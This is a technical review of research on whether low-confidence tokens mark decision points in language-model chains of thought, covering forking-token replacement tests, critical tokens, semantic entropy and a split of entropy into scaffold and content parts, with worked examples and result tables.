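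A single next-token distribution can't show whether the model is unsure because it lacks knowledge or because many words would fit. A model may assign 2% probability to each of fifty names when inventing the founder of an imaginary company, and do the same when trying to recall the founder of a real but obscure one. The entropy is 3.91 nats in both cases, but only the second has a correct answer, which the model will probably get wrong.

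One way to tell variety from ignorance is to compare models that differ in their parameters. Baan and colleagues explain that the variation among such models gives information about how uncertain the parameters are. Suppose two models must choose between the names Ford and Benson. If both give each name 50%, this may be variety, although both models could also be equally ignorant. If one is certain of Ford and the other of Benson, at least one hasn't learned the fact. Averaging their distributions gives 50% for each name in either case, with an entropy of 0.69 nats, but in the second case each model's own entropy is 0. A model can therefore be ignorant without being unsure, and a search for low confidence would miss this kind of mistake.

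Researchers often call the two kinds aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the data and can't be reduced, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model and can be. Baan and colleagues object that the source of uncertainty doesn't determine whether it can be reduced. For example, a model may be unsure of a shopkeeper's name because many names would fit, yet the prompt can remove that uncertainty by saying she is called Ana. Wiegreffe and colleagues did much the same for synonyms by listing the options. If an instruction that affects only the wording removes a model's uncertainty about a word, that word probably wasn't a decision about the problem.

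Ignorance is different because it can affect the outcome even when the model isn't choosing a plan. If a physics solution needs the density of mercury and the model doesn't know it, the number it writes will determine the answer. That position is a decision point if we define one by its effect on the answer, but not if we define one as a choice of plan. If the solution only mentions the density in passing, a wrong value makes the text less accurate but doesn't change the answer.

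### Three kinds of name

A common objection to using low confidence as a marker of decisions is that it will pick out names instead. Whether this is right depends on the name's role in the text.

An invented name is the best example for the objection, because the model is very unsure of it and another name would usually work equally well. But a choice of name that looks arbitrary to a reader can still determine whether a program runs. In Python, `sum` is a built-in function that adds up a list. If a program uses `sum` as a variable name and later calls the function, it crashes. Naming the variable `total` would have avoided the crash.

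When a question asks for a name, the choice of name decides the answer. In the example from Bigelow and colleagues, GPT-3.5's answer was nearly settled once it had written "Mia". But a model may be unsure only about which form of the name to use. For example, it could be certain that Mozart composed *The Magic Flute* but equally likely to begin its answer with "Mozart" or "Wolfgang".

A name copied from the prompt should cause little uncertainty, because the model has already seen it. The evidence for this is indirect. Oh and colleagues found that rare words became more surprising when the models were given less of the earlier text, but they didn't separately examine names already mentioned in the text. Even when a name is available to copy, the model may be unsure which word to use. If Ana is the only person in a problem about counting apples, choosing between "Ana" and "she" doesn't affect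 the answer. If the problem also involves Ben, confusing the two people could make the model count the wrong person's apples.

So the objection holds for most invented names but not for names that are answers. It would matter for copied names only if models often have low confidence when producing them.

### How many uncertain tokens are names?

Neither of the large counts of uncertain tokens shows what share are names or rare words. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* excludes most rare words from its lists, and Liu and colleagues counted personal names together with nouns like "apple".

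Their figures for code are weak evidence that made-up names could be important. The table divides code into keywords, operators, numbers, spaces and other categories, which together account for 99.9% of the tokens but only 37% of the low-confidence ones. The other 63% of the low-confidence tokens, about 29,000, are in some category that the table omits. None of the listed categories covers the names that a program gives to its own variables. Almost every program has such names, so the 99.9% is probably a share of the tokens in the listed categories, not of all tokens.

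Variable names are an obvious candidate. A model can call a running total `total`, `result` or `s`, but must then keep using that name, as it would with the name of an invented shopkeeper. But Liu and colleagues don't report what the missing tokens are. Some may be text inside the program, or function names that have to be exactly right. To find out, someone would need to label each uncertain token by its role and count the first mention of a name separately from its repetitions.

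## Does changing a low-confidence token change the answer?

The direct way to test whether the answer depends on an uncertain token is to replace it with a different one, let the model continue, and see whether the answer changes. Knowing that the token is a name, a connective or a number isn't enough to tell.

### Forcing the alternative

The experimenter cuts off a finished response just before one token and looks up the probability that the model gave to each candidate at that position. For each plausible candidate, the experimenter adds it to the shortened response and has the model continue to a final answer enough times to estimate how often each answer occurs. This gives one distribution of answers per candidate. The position is a decision point by outcome if these distributions differ by more than sampling noise.

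In the dumpling problem, nearly all continuations from "Multiplying" and "Adding" should end in 15, so the test would find no fork there. The number of people should be a fork, because continuations from "5" should end in 15 and those from "4" in 12. But Bigelow and colleagues would miss this fork because they try only candidates with a probability of at least 5%, and "4" has a probability of 3%.

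They sampled 30 continuations from each candidate and had a second model, Google's Gemini Flash, extract the final answers. They compared candidates by the distance

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_a \left(o_w(a) - o_{w^*}(a)\right)^2}$$

where $o_w(a)$ is the share of answer $a$ after candidate $w$, and $w^*$ is the token in the original response. A distance above 0.6 counted as a fork in their main results. If only two answers are possible, the share of each has to move by more than $0.6/\sqrt{2}$, or 42 percentage points. This is a strict standard. A token that lowered the chance of success from 90% to 60% wouldn't meet it.

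### Cost and noise

A cut at a random position leaves half of the response to write again, on average. For a response of $n$ tokens, with $c$ candidates per position and $S$ continuations from each, the model therefore has to write about

$$\frac{S\,c\,n^2}{2}$$

tokens. With 30 continuations, three candidates and a response of 150 tokens, that comes to about a million, which matches the cost that Bigelow and colleagues give for one response (about $2 at the time). They could afford roughly 30 responses per task. Because the cost grows with the square of the length, a chain of thought with 10,000 tokens would take 4.5 billion tokens, or $9,000 at the same price. He and colleagues give the need for such rollouts as a reason why they can't measure a token's contribution directly during training, and they fall back on entropy.

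Every version of the test that uses less compute is less thorough. The search for pivotal tokens in the Phi-4 report estimates the chance of success at both ends of a stretch of text, and splits the stretch only if the two estimates differ enough. So it can miss a drop followed by a recovery, as can Ko and colleagues' four-token chunks. Other researchers test only the most uncertain positions, or sample only one continuation per candidate.

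Noise also limits what these experiments can detect. Suppose two candidates have the same effect, and half of the continuations from each end in a particular answer. With 30 continuations per candidate, the difference between the two measured shares has a standard error of $\sqrt{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5/30}$, or 13 points, so a difference of 20 points would not be unusual. With 64 continuations, the standard error is 9 points. A true difference of 5 points would need about 800 continuations per candidate to reach two standard errors. A study with 30 or 64 continuations per candidate can therefore find large forks but can't rule out small ones, which may add up over a long chain.

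Bigelow and colleagues' strict threshold filters out most of this noise, since 42 points is more than three standard errors. But their printed formula also weights each continuation by its probability, which counts probability twice because the model already sampled the continuations in proportion to their probabilities. If one 100-token continuation has an average log-probability of −0.2 per token and another has −0.3, the first gets 22,000 times the weight of the second. Unless their code corrects for this, one or two of the 30 continuations may determine the distribution.

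### What forked in GPT-3.5

In the first of two analyses, Bigelow and colleagues calculated the distribution of answers at each position, before the model picks a token, and measured how far it had moved since the start of the response. They then used a statistical model to look for sudden changes in this distance. They report a change point if the odds that at least one exists exceed nine to one.

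Their second analysis covers tokens that the model could have written but didn't. If $h_t$ is the total probability of the forking candidates at position $t$, the chance of finishing the response without sampling any of them is

$$\prod_t (1-h_t)$$

(The paper prints a different formula, one minus the product of the $h_t$, which would give values close to 1. The reported values fit the standard formula above.)

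| Task | Responses with a change point (%) | Chance of avoiding every fork (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip: say whether a coin is still heads up | 0 | 20 |
| LastLetter: join the last letters of four names | 63 | 30 |
| AQuA: multiple-choice maths | 30 | 33 |
| GSM8K: school maths | 27 | 18 |
| MMLU: multiple-choice exam questions | 43 | 13 |
| HotpotQA: questions that combine several facts | 32 | 26 |
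| StoryCloze: write a story with one of two endings | 7 | 27 |

In five of the seven tasks, between a quarter and two thirds of GPT-3.5's responses contained a point where the likely answer changed abruptly. This shows that such forks occur, but GPT-3.5 is several generations old and wrote short solutions, so we can't infer from these percentages how often a current reasoning model forks.

The right-hand column mixes confident and uncertain positions. Thirty positions that each have a 5% chance of a fork give a survival rate of 21%, and so do five positions that each have a 27% chance. Bigelow and colleagues observed both patterns. Survival mostly fell gradually, but a few tokens caused sharp drops.

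The CoinFlip results also look inconsistent. If there is an 80% chance of sampling a token that shifts the answer distribution by 42 points, the answers should vary widely from the start. Yet no response had a change point, and Bigelow and colleagues say that in most responses without one, the model stayed confident of a single outcome throughout. Weighting continuations by their probability could produce both the large shift and the steady confidence. When one or two continuations dominate, each answer distribution looks more certain than it is, and the distance between two distributions looks larger.

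Many kinds of tokens forked. One response to a physics question settled on a wrong answer when it gave an acceleration as 9.8 m/s². The model gave the "9" a probability of 54% and "8" a probability of 29%, and the equation in the previous sentence came to 8.9, the correct answer. The entropy at that position was at least 0.99 nats, so the 0.672 threshold from *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* would have flagged it. Low confidence did mark a decision here, but the decision was about a number rather than how to approach the problem.

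In a school maths problem about electricity use, the most likely final answer depended on the token after "weekly consumption". It was $3,528 if the model opened a parenthesis and $504 if it wrote "by". Both answers are wrong (the correct one is 21), so checking only whether the final answer is correct would miss this fork. Bigelow and colleagues also list space characters and the choice between "that" and "who" among the forks, so a filter that discards punctuation and function words as mere wording would miss some real forks.

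In AQuA, MMLU and LastLetter, many change points came near the end of the response, where the model may simply be writing out its answer. Such a token determines the answer only in a trivial sense, so the percentages overstate the importance of some forks.

The main results don't show what share of the uncertain positions forked, or whether uncertain positions forked more often than confident ones. The 5% cutoff excludes any position where the top token has a probability above 95%.

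### Where a wrong solution becomes hopeless

In *Critical Tokens Matter*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) took 200 incorrect solutions by Llama 3 8B, half to GSM8K problems and half to MATH problems, and sampled 64 continuations after every token. They call a token critical if it is the first one after which all 64 continuations fail and the success rate stays below 5% after every later token.

They found such a token in all 100 MATH solutions and in 99 of the GSM8K solutions, and concluded that critical tokens exist. But the definition almost guarantees this result, because continuations can hardly succeed once a solution has stated a wrong final answer. There has to be a first token after which they all fail. It's more informative to ask where that token is and what happens without it.

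In one experiment, researchers blocked the critical token, made the model pick another one at the same position, and sampled again. About 30% of the new continuations were correct, compared with none before. In the main example, solutions containing "owed" never reached the right answer, but those with "paid" in the same place often did.

Part of this improvement is also built in. Let $p$ be the probability of the critical token, $r$ the success rate after its replacements, and $s$ the success rate just before the model picks. Since nothing succeeds after the critical token,

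$$s = (1-p)\,r$$

At least one of the 64 attempts from the token before the critical one succeeded, or that token would have been critical itself (barring a later recovery). So $s$ is probably above zero, which makes $r$ larger than $s$. If $p$ is 0.5, a 30% success rate after replacement implies only a 15% chance of success before the critical token. Lin and colleagues also report that over 90% of the problems had at least one correct solution among 64 new attempts, but a success rate of 5% per attempt would produce at least one correct solution 96% of the time.

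A control with random positions would show how much of the gain is specific to critical tokens. *Finding the Cracks* (2026) includes one, although it finds critical tokens by a different method, which it calls paraphrastic probing. On 100 incorrect solutions to MATH problems, replacing those tokens improved accuracy significantly more than replacing random tokens, so some positions matter more than others. In neither comparison were positions selected by confidence, so neither shows that the model is uncertain at the important ones.

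Of Lin and colleagues' 100 critical tokens from each dataset, numbers and operators made up 45 in GSM8K and 56 in MATH, function words 18 and 23, and punctuation marks 15 and 5. The study doesn't report each type's share of all tokens, so we can't calculate how overrepresented each type is among critical tokens, which we could do for AdaptiveStep. But these counts look quite different from the list of the most uncertain words in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, where connectives stand out.

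The critical token often differed from the token that human annotators marked as the error, doing so in 65 of the GSM8K solutions and 87 of the MATH ones. In GSM8K, 33 critical tokens came before the marked error and 32 after it. In MATH, 56 came before and 31 after. Evidently, a solution can still reach the right answer for a while after a visible mistake. It can also become very unlikely to do so before the mistake appears, which Lin and colleagues take as a sign that critical tokens capture deeper problems.

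Sampling noise could explain some of the early critical tokens. If the true success rate is 1%, there is a 53% chance that all 64 continuations fail. A solution that is almost certain to go wrong in the next line may therefore have its critical token marked a few words too early. The definition also marks the last step of a decline, which may not be the largest. If one token lowers the chance of success from 60% to 2% and a later one lowers it from 2% to 0, the second may count as the critical token even though the first caused nearly all of the decline. Ko and colleagues' cliff tokens avoid this second problem because they are defined by the size of the drop.

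### "Company" or "company's"

Pang, Cao and Luo (2025) designed a test in *Reasoning Pattern Matters* to separate real forks from positions where a model is unsure only of the wording. They object that entropy-based methods flag positions where the leading candidates mean nearly the same thing. In their example, the two leading candidates were "company" and "company's", and entropy was high even though the choice did not affect the conclusion.

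The models had to answer yes or no to whether two numbers in a company's financial documents refer to the same fact, such as a count of shares in a table and the same count in a paragraph. For each response, the test replaces the token at each of the five highest-entropy positions with the three most probable alternatives, one at a time. The model then writes ten continuations from each alternative. A position counts as a forking token if more than half of the continuations from any one alternative end in a different answer from the original response.

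Pang and colleagues illustrate the result with a response that has three forks: whether one number concerns a "transferred" or a "financial" item, whether the other number belongs to 2024 or 2023, and whether the two numbers are "different" or "consistent". The first two are questions of interpretation that determine the answer, while the third is almost the answer itself.

Pang and colleagues ran this procedure on a test set of 40,000 examples, which means up to 200,000 high-entropy positions for each model. They report which words were most common among the positions that survived, but not what share survived. That share would have been a direct estimate of precision, meaning how often a response's most uncertain tokens can change its answer.

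Those words are still of some use. They included "different", "not", "annual" and "firm" for a model that had learned from human-written explanations before reinforcement learning, and "but", "if", "because" and "possible" for a model trained by reinforcement learning alone. Connectives can therefore pass a test of outcomes, so they are not all interchangeable openers. Pang and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that the first model had learned the steps the task requires.

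The test lacks a baseline, however. It compares continuations from each alternative with the single answer in the original response, rather than with continuations from the original token. On a borderline question, the model might contradict its original answer in 40% of continuations whichever token it uses. Each alternative would then have a 17% chance of at least six of its ten continuations disagreeing with that answer. With three alternatives, the chance that at least one reaches this threshold is 42%. The test could therefore label "Company's" a forking token even if changing it had no effect on the answer. Sampling ten continuations from the original token as well would help reveal such false positives.

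The procedure also sets no minimum probability for the alternatives, so a position can count as a fork because of a token that the model would rarely write. It tests only the five most uncertain positions, so it can remove false alarms from an entropy-based search but can't find decisions that the search missed or measure the search's recall.

### A test at every token

To compare forks with confidence, someone has to test confident positions too. Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*, did this for correct solutions to GSM8K problems. At every token, they replaced the model's choice with its second choice and let it finish by greedy decoding, then did the same with its third choice. If both attempts ended in a wrong answer, they called the original token critical. (Lin and colleagues use the same word for tokens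 that ruin a solution, whereas these are tokens that a correct solution needs.)

Between 6.7% and 11.6% of tokens were critical, depending on the model. For three of the five models, Ruan and colleagues also compared the average entropy at critical tokens with the average at all other tokens.

| Model | Critical tokens (% of all) | Entropy, critical | Entropy, other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.67 | 0.196 | 0.211 |
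| OLMo2-7B | 11.61 | 0.973 | 1.269 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.75 | 1.705 | 1.671 |

If low confidence marked the tokens that matter, the values in the first entropy column should be clearly higher than those in the second. They are slightly lower for Qwen, distinctly lower for OLMo and barely higher for Llama. The average probability of the token the model chose shows no consistent pattern either, at 0.905 and 0.904 for Qwen. Ruan and colleagues conclude that there is no systematic gap. If the whole distributions were as similar as the averages, flagging the most uncertain fifth of Qwen's tokens would work no better than flagging a fifth at random. It would find a fifth of the critical tokens, and about 7.7% of the flagged tokens would be critical.

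This is the most direct evidence here against using low confidence as a marker of decision points, but a token can count as critical even when the model is very unlikely to choose anything else. After "5 × 3 =", a model may give "15" a probability of 0.999. Its second and third choices might be "18" and "12", which would both lead to a wrong answer, so "15" is critical. But the model would hardly ever write "18" in its own attempts, so it isn't choosing between "15" and "18" in any practical sense. Numbers made up more than 80% of Qwen's critical tokens, so many of them may be of this kind.

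Ruan and colleagues therefore measured which tokens a solution needs, which is different from measuring which tokens are decision points. A decision point by outcome requires alternatives that the model might take. If we weight each alternative by its probability, a position where the model is nearly certain to write "15" contributes almost nothing, as the entropy bound requires. The same table would probably show a clearer relationship with entropy if it counted only alternatives above some minimum probability, but Ruan and colleagues don't report that version.

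Their rule can also miss real decision points. If replacing a token with the model's second choice ruins the solution but replacing it with the third doesn't, the token doesn't count as critical, even if the model gave its first two choices equal probability. Each replacement also gets only one greedy continuation, so the test doesn't measure how often attempts would succeed. Using a single continuation made it possible to test every token. Running all the positions of a response in parallel cut the time for 1,000 Qwen solutions on eight A100 processors from more than 13 hours to half an hour.

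The averages could hide a relationship within particular types of token. Most numbers in a simple sum are easy to predict and essential, while many words are uncertain and replaceable, which alone would lower the average entropy of critical tokens. Uncertain numbers might still be more likely to be critical than predictable ones. Splitting the entropies by type of token would show whether they are.

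The only numerical comparison between a position's entropy and the measured change in answers is Ruan and colleagues' table, which covers short solutions to school problems. None of the other three analyses gives a correlation between the two. Bigelow and colleagues' main analysis leaves out positions where the model is nearly certain, and Pang and colleagues look only at the most uncertain positions. Lin and colleagues sort their critical tokens by word type and location but not by the model's confidence.

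Ko and colleagues' results support a more favourable view of confidence, since cliff tokens hardly ever occurred where the model was nearly certain of another token. These results are compatible with Ruan and colleagues' because Ko and colleagues looked only at tokens that the model had sampled itself. A nearly certain token can be essential to a solution even though the model seldom samples a different one.

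### Confident mistakes

A model may also be nearly certain of something false. Suppose it gives a wrong formula a probability of 99% and the right one 1%. Switching to the right formula would raise the chance of a correct answer from 0 to 90%, but a search for low-confidence tokens would miss this choice.

Most replacement tests wouldn't find it either. The model has a 1% chance of picking the right formula and a 90% chance of success if it does, so its chance of success beforehand is 0.9%. Writing the wrong formula lowers that to zero, a drop far too small for the token to count as a cliff token. A test that tries only alternatives with a probability of at least 5% would leave out the right formula. Ruan and colleagues would try it if it ranked second or third, but they tested only solutions that were already correct.

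Whether this position counts as a decision point depends on why one is asking. It is the best place to repair the solution, since one change here raises the chance of success from nearly zero to 90%. But it doesn't explain why the model's attempts differ from one another, because 99 out of 100 use the same formula. Low confidence can mark only decision points that explain such differences.

Lin and colleagues' method comes closest to finding such mistakes, because it blocks the critical token however probable it was. But it would tend to identify the wrong token as critical. At a success rate of 0.9%, all 64 continuations from a token fail 56% of the time. If three tokens with that success rate come before the formula, there is a 91% chance that all 64 continuations fail for at least one of them, and the method would then choose a token before the formula. Blocking that token wouldn't help,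 because the model would still write the same wrong formula.

The average success rate of 30% after replacement suggests that many of the critical tokens were at positions with real alternatives. The probabilities of those tokens would show how many wrong solutions began with a low-confidence token and how many began with a mistake to which the model gave a probability near 1.

How to fix a wrong answer depends on how confident the model was when it made the mistake. If it drew the worse of two plausible tokens, sampling again may fix the answer. But if it was 99% sure of a wrong formula, a hundred new attempts would produce the right one about once, and the most common answer would still be wrong.

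### Choices made before the token

A model may also have made a choice before it writes the token that expresses it. To predict each token, the network computes long lists of numbers called activations, which hold the information it has derived from the text so far. For example, the activations may already determine that a proof will use induction before the model writes the word "induction".

In the earlier paper, Bigelow and his colleagues suggested that activations might predict forks without the computation that sampling requires. Bigelow also worked on *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which examines whether models represent the other paths they could take during a chain of thought.

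According to their poster, Zur and colleagues estimated the distribution of answers at each token with the replacement test from *Forking Paths*. They predicted that distribution from the model's activations with linear probes, which are weighted sums fitted to known examples. They also tried to change the distribution by steering the model using difference in means. In its usual form, this method averages the activations from two kinds of text and adds the difference between the averages to the model's activations as it writes.

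The poster reports a clear correlation between a model's uncertainty at a token and how easily the model can be steered there. This fits the idea that a model commits gradually and is hard to divert once it has. But the poster describes steering and predicting the distribution of outcomes, so the uncertainty appears to be about the answer, not the next token. A model can give one answer a high probability while its next-token probability is split between words such as "company" and "company's". The correlation therefore doesn't show that next-token entropy marks the places where steering works.

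Some correlation would also arise even if the activations held no special record of the alternatives, because the same change in log-odds moves a probability near 50% more than one near 99%. If steering adds 1 to the log-odds of an answer, a probability of 50% rises to 73%, but a probability of 99% rises only to 99.6%. The probes are more direct evidence of what the activations contain. If a probe could predict the answer long before a reader could guess it from the text, that would be good evidence of a choice made in advance.

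Bigelow and colleagues drew the opposite lesson from their forks, suggesting that models without a hidden chain of thought may decide what to say as they go. They argue that a person who accidentally says "hole" when telling a story about a hotel will correct the slip, whereas a language model may change the story to fit. The fork at the parenthesis is a striking example, since nobody would plan an answer around a punctuation mark.

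Both views can be right, but about different positions. Before a fork, a model's activations may favour one answer by 60 to 40, and the sampled token may then decide the answer. At other positions, the activations may favour one answer so strongly that no plausible token would change it. The replacement test can distinguish these cases, but in the second it can't show where the model made its choice. If the model chooses induction while reading the problem, every continuation will use induction, and the outcomes won't diverge at any position in the chain of thought.

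Replacing a token can also fail to change a choice that the model has already made. If an experimenter forces the model to write "Adding", it might continue with "the people gives 5, and 5 × 3 = 15". The answers would be the same as before, and the correct conclusion would be that the word didn't affect them. But this wouldn't show whether the model had two methods available or had settled on multiplication and worked around the forced word. Distinguishing these possibilities would require comparing the methods in the continuations as well as the answers, or intervening on the activations while leaving the text unchanged.

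## Can uncertainty about wording be separated from uncertainty about content?

A replacement test can show that two words are interchangeable, but only after the model has written many continuations. Researchers who look for false statements in a model's output have a similar problem, because a model may have low confidence in the wording of a fact that it reliably gets right. Their methods for setting aside uncertainty about wording might also help to find decision points.

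### Grouping answers by meaning

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. The model first answers the same question several times. A much smaller model then judges whether one answer implies another, and two answers go into the same group if each implies the other. The comparison includes the question, because "Paris" on its own isn't a statement and can't imply "The capital of France is Paris". The probability of a meaning $c$ is the sum of the probabilities of the responses $r$ in its group, and semantic entropy is the entropy of these sums:

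$$p(c) = \sum_{r \in c} p(r), \qquad H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_c p(c) \ln p(c)$$

In their example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The ordinary entropy of these answers is 0.94 nats. The first two mean the same thing, so semantic entropy counts them as one answer with a probability of 0.9, which lowers the entropy to 0.33 nats.

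A real model can give too many answers to list, so the groups have to come from a sample. Kuhn and colleagues estimate the entropy with a formula that, read literally, averages $-\ln p(c)$ over the groups with equal weight. In the Paris example this gives 1.20 nats instead of 0.33, because London counts as much as Paris. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false output, avoids this by using each group's share of the sampled answers as both its probability and its weight. If nine out of ten answers mean Paris, the result is again 0.33.

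Kuhn and colleagues report that semantic entropy predicted the correctness of a model's answers better than ordinary entropy did. They also labelled 300 answers by hand and found that the automatic grouping was correct for 92.7% on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. But a model that always gives the same wrong answer has a semantic entropy of 0. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore try to detect only confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) adds that the probabilities of whole responses can be very sensitive to small changes in the model.

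Semantic entropy measures uncertainty about a question, not about a position in the reasoning. One could apply it to a position by running a replacement test there and measuring how much knowing the token reduces the semantic entropy of the final answer. That reduction is the mutual information between the token and the answer, with answers grouped by meaning. For a maths problem, matching "15" with "fifteen dumplings" is easy, and sampling the solutions takes nearly all the compute. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains probes to estimate semantic entropy from a model's activations, which could reduce the compute needed.

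### Why half a sentence is harder to group

An approach that takes less compute is to group the candidates for the next word by meaning and ignore uncertainty within each group. This is difficult because an unfinished sentence often has no definite meaning. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025), which estimates semantic entropy from fewer samples, assumes that each response has exactly one meaning in the context of its question. That is reasonable for "It's Paris", but "It's" could continue with either "Paris" or "London", so it belongs to neither group. We have to sample continuations to find out whether "It's" and "The" lead to the same answers.

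Fadeeva and colleagues nevertheless group single words in their method, claim-conditioned probability (CCP). They want to keep a model's uncertainty about a fact while removing its uncertainty about which fact to give next and how to word it. At each word, they take the ten most probable candidates and put each in turn in place of the word that the model wrote. A second model then compares each new version with the original text. If the new version implies the original, it counts as the same claim in different words. If it contradicts the original, it counts as a different claim of the same kind, such as another field of study. If it does neither, the candidate belongs to some other kind of claim and drops out of the calculation:

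$$\text{CCP} = \frac{\text{probability of words that imply the original}}{\text{probability of words that imply or contradict it}}$$

Suppose a model has written "She graduated in" and gives "painting" a probability of 0.45, "art" 0.18, "sculpture" 0.07 and "1998" 0.30. The entropy is 1.22 nats, and "painting" looks uncertain. If "art" counts as another way to say "painting", CCP is (0.45 + 0.18)/(0.45 + 0.18 + 0.07), or 0.90. The calculation leaves out "1998" because it gives the year she graduated, not her subject. A strict judge might not count "art" as "painting", since a degree in art needn't be in painting. The calculation would then leave out "art" too, and CCP would be 0.45/(0.45 + 0.07), or 0.87.

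The CCP score for a whole claim is one minus the product of the CCPs of its words. On 100 hand-checked claims from biographies by Vicuna, an open model, a false claim had a higher uncertainty score than a true one 78% of the time with CCP and 69% with the highest token entropy in the claim. Guessing would give 50%. CCP also did better than entropy for the other models, although some of the differences were small.

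One of their tests shows how difficult it is to judge meaning in the middle of a sentence. With automatic labels for Vicuna's claims, CCP reached 66% when the second model was given the words before the word in question from the same claim, 64% with no context, and 59% with the whole sentence up to that word. Fadeeva and colleagues explain that a long context makes the two versions almost identical, so the second model too often classifies one as implying the other. A word in a chain of thought may depend on many earlier lines, so the problem could be worse there.

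CCP also removes uncertainty that matters in reasoning. The order of the facts doesn't affect a biography's accuracy, but in a chain of thought, what to say next is often the decision. For example, using induction doesn't contradict using a direct proof, so CCP would probably exclude a model's uncertainty about which to use. Fadeeva and colleagues also set CCP to 1 for function words, which improves fact-checking. However, "but", "if" and "because" were among the words that changed answers in Pang and colleagues' tests.

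### Splitting the entropy of one token

In their "channel audit", Papamichalis and Ruane classify tokens without judging meaning. They fix a set of tokens in advance, called the scaffold, which contains 71 connectives and similar words, such as "wait", "so", "however" and "let", along with formatting, punctuation and spaces. Every other token counts as content, including mathematical operators such as + and ×.

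Let $s$ be the total probability that a model gives to scaffold tokens at some position. Picking the next token is equivalent to first choosing between scaffold and content, then choosing a token within that group. The entropy splits in the same way:

$$H = H_b(s) + s\,H_S + (1-s)\,H_C$$

The first term, $H_b(s) = -s\ln s - (1-s)\ln(1-s)$, is the uncertainty about whether a scaffold token comes next. $H_S$ is the entropy among scaffold tokens once their probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, and $H_C$ is the same for content tokens. The equation holds exactly for any choice of scaffold.

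Total entropy $H$ and content entropy $H_C$ can rank two positions in opposite orders. In this invented example from the dumpling problem, the first position has the higher $H$ and the second has the higher $H_C$. At the start of a sentence, the model assigns a probability of 0.15 each to "So", "Thus", "Now" and "Then", 0.36 to "5" and 0.04 to "4". Later, when it has to state the number of dumplings, it assigns 0.475 each to "15" and "8" and 0.05 to a comma.

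| Position | $s$ | $H_b(s)$ | $s\,H_S$ | $(1-s)\,H_C$ | Total $H$ | Content $H_C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of sentence | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.13 | 1.63 | 0.33 |
| Number of dumplings | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.69 |

The start of the sentence has nearly twice the total entropy of the number of dumplings, but only about half its content entropy. The model chooses between multiplying and adding 5 and 3 when it writes that number. Papamichalis and Ruane construct a more extreme pair, in which the position with slightly higher total entropy has one sixteenth of the other's content entropy.

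Content entropy can be high even when the model is very unlikely to write a content token. Suppose a model gives a full stop a probability of 0.99 and divides the remaining 0.01 equally among a hundred content words. The content entropy is $\ln 100$, or 4.61 nats, but the total entropy is only 0.10 nats. This position would rank near the top by content entropy, although with so little total entropy it can hardly affect the answer on average. Multiplying $H_C$ by $1-s$, here 0.01, reduces it to 0.05 nats. Papamichalis and Ruane list this product as an alternative score, but their main comparisons use $H_C$.

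### How much of the uncertainty is scaffold?

They call a position scaffold-driven if the first two terms of the equation add up to more than the third. For each model, they then measured what share of the most uncertain fifth of positions was scaffold-driven. Some models read the reference solutions to GSM8K problems, and others wrote their own. The distilled model in the table is a small Qwen model trained on chains of thought from DeepSeek's R1, a much larger reasoning model.

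| Model | Reading reference solutions (%) | Writing its own (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0 | – |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.0 | – |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.7 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruction-tuned | 24.3 | 32.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.6 | – |
| R1-distilled Qwen-1.5B | 41.4 | 34.6 |

Papamichalis and Ruane report 26–41% for the maths-trained and distilled models, compared with 0–3% for GPT-2 and the Pythia family. GPT-2 and Pythia are older and use different tokens, so the Qwen models are easier to compare with one another, but they still differ in whatever else their developers changed between releases. The large gap between the distilled model and the two ordinary ones appears only when all three are run on the same solutions, and it shrinks to at most three points when they generate their own.

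For most of the uncertain positions, then, content tokens contribute at least half of the entropy. Papamichalis and Ruane describe the high-entropy tokens in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* as overwhelmingly connectives. But in their own data from the distilled model's solutions to GSM8K problems, scaffold tokens of every kind made up only 32% of the most uncertain fifth of positions. The model gave scaffold tokens an average probability of 28% over all positions, so they were barely more common among the uncertain ones. Scaffold includes punctuation and spaces, which are often predictable, so connectives alone could still be much more common at uncertain positions than elsewhere.

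Ranking positions by content entropy instead of total entropy changes which ones a method selects. In the same solutions, only 57% of the positions in the top fifth by total entropy were also in the top fifth by content entropy.

These percentages depend heavily on what counts as scaffold. When Papamichalis and Ruane added 81 function words, such as articles, prepositions and pronouns, to the scaffold list, the scaffold-driven share for one Pythia model rose from 0.4% to 28.9%. For the distilled model, content's contribution to the average entropy fell from 62% to 31%. Models can still be meaningfully compared using the same list, but no single percentage measures how much of a model's uncertainty concerns wording.

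### Does content entropy pick out more useful tokens?

The compression tests give a partial answer. Papamichalis and Ruane took a model's chain of thought, deleted the boxed final answer, and had the model answer the question using only some of the remaining tokens. One rule for choosing tokens kept those with the highest surprisal. Another considered only content tokens and ranked them against each other by surprisal. Using entropy instead of surprisal gave almost the same results.

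The chains often stated the answer in a sentence before the box, so a model could copy it instead of using the reasoning. In a second round, Papamichalis and Ruane also deleted the chain's final sentence and every other appearance of the correct answer. The table shows the distilled model's accuracy on GSM8K when each rule kept half the tokens.

| What remained of the chain | Restated answers left in (%) | Restated answers removed (%) |
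|---|---|---|
| Highest surprisal, all tokens | 20.2 | 8.3 |
| Highest surprisal, content only | 52.0 | 12.0 |
| Random scattered tokens | 38.7 | 12.4 |
| Random unbroken block | 61.6 | 40.5 |
| Last half | 75.1 | 39.1 |
| Whole chain | 75.5 | 41.2 |

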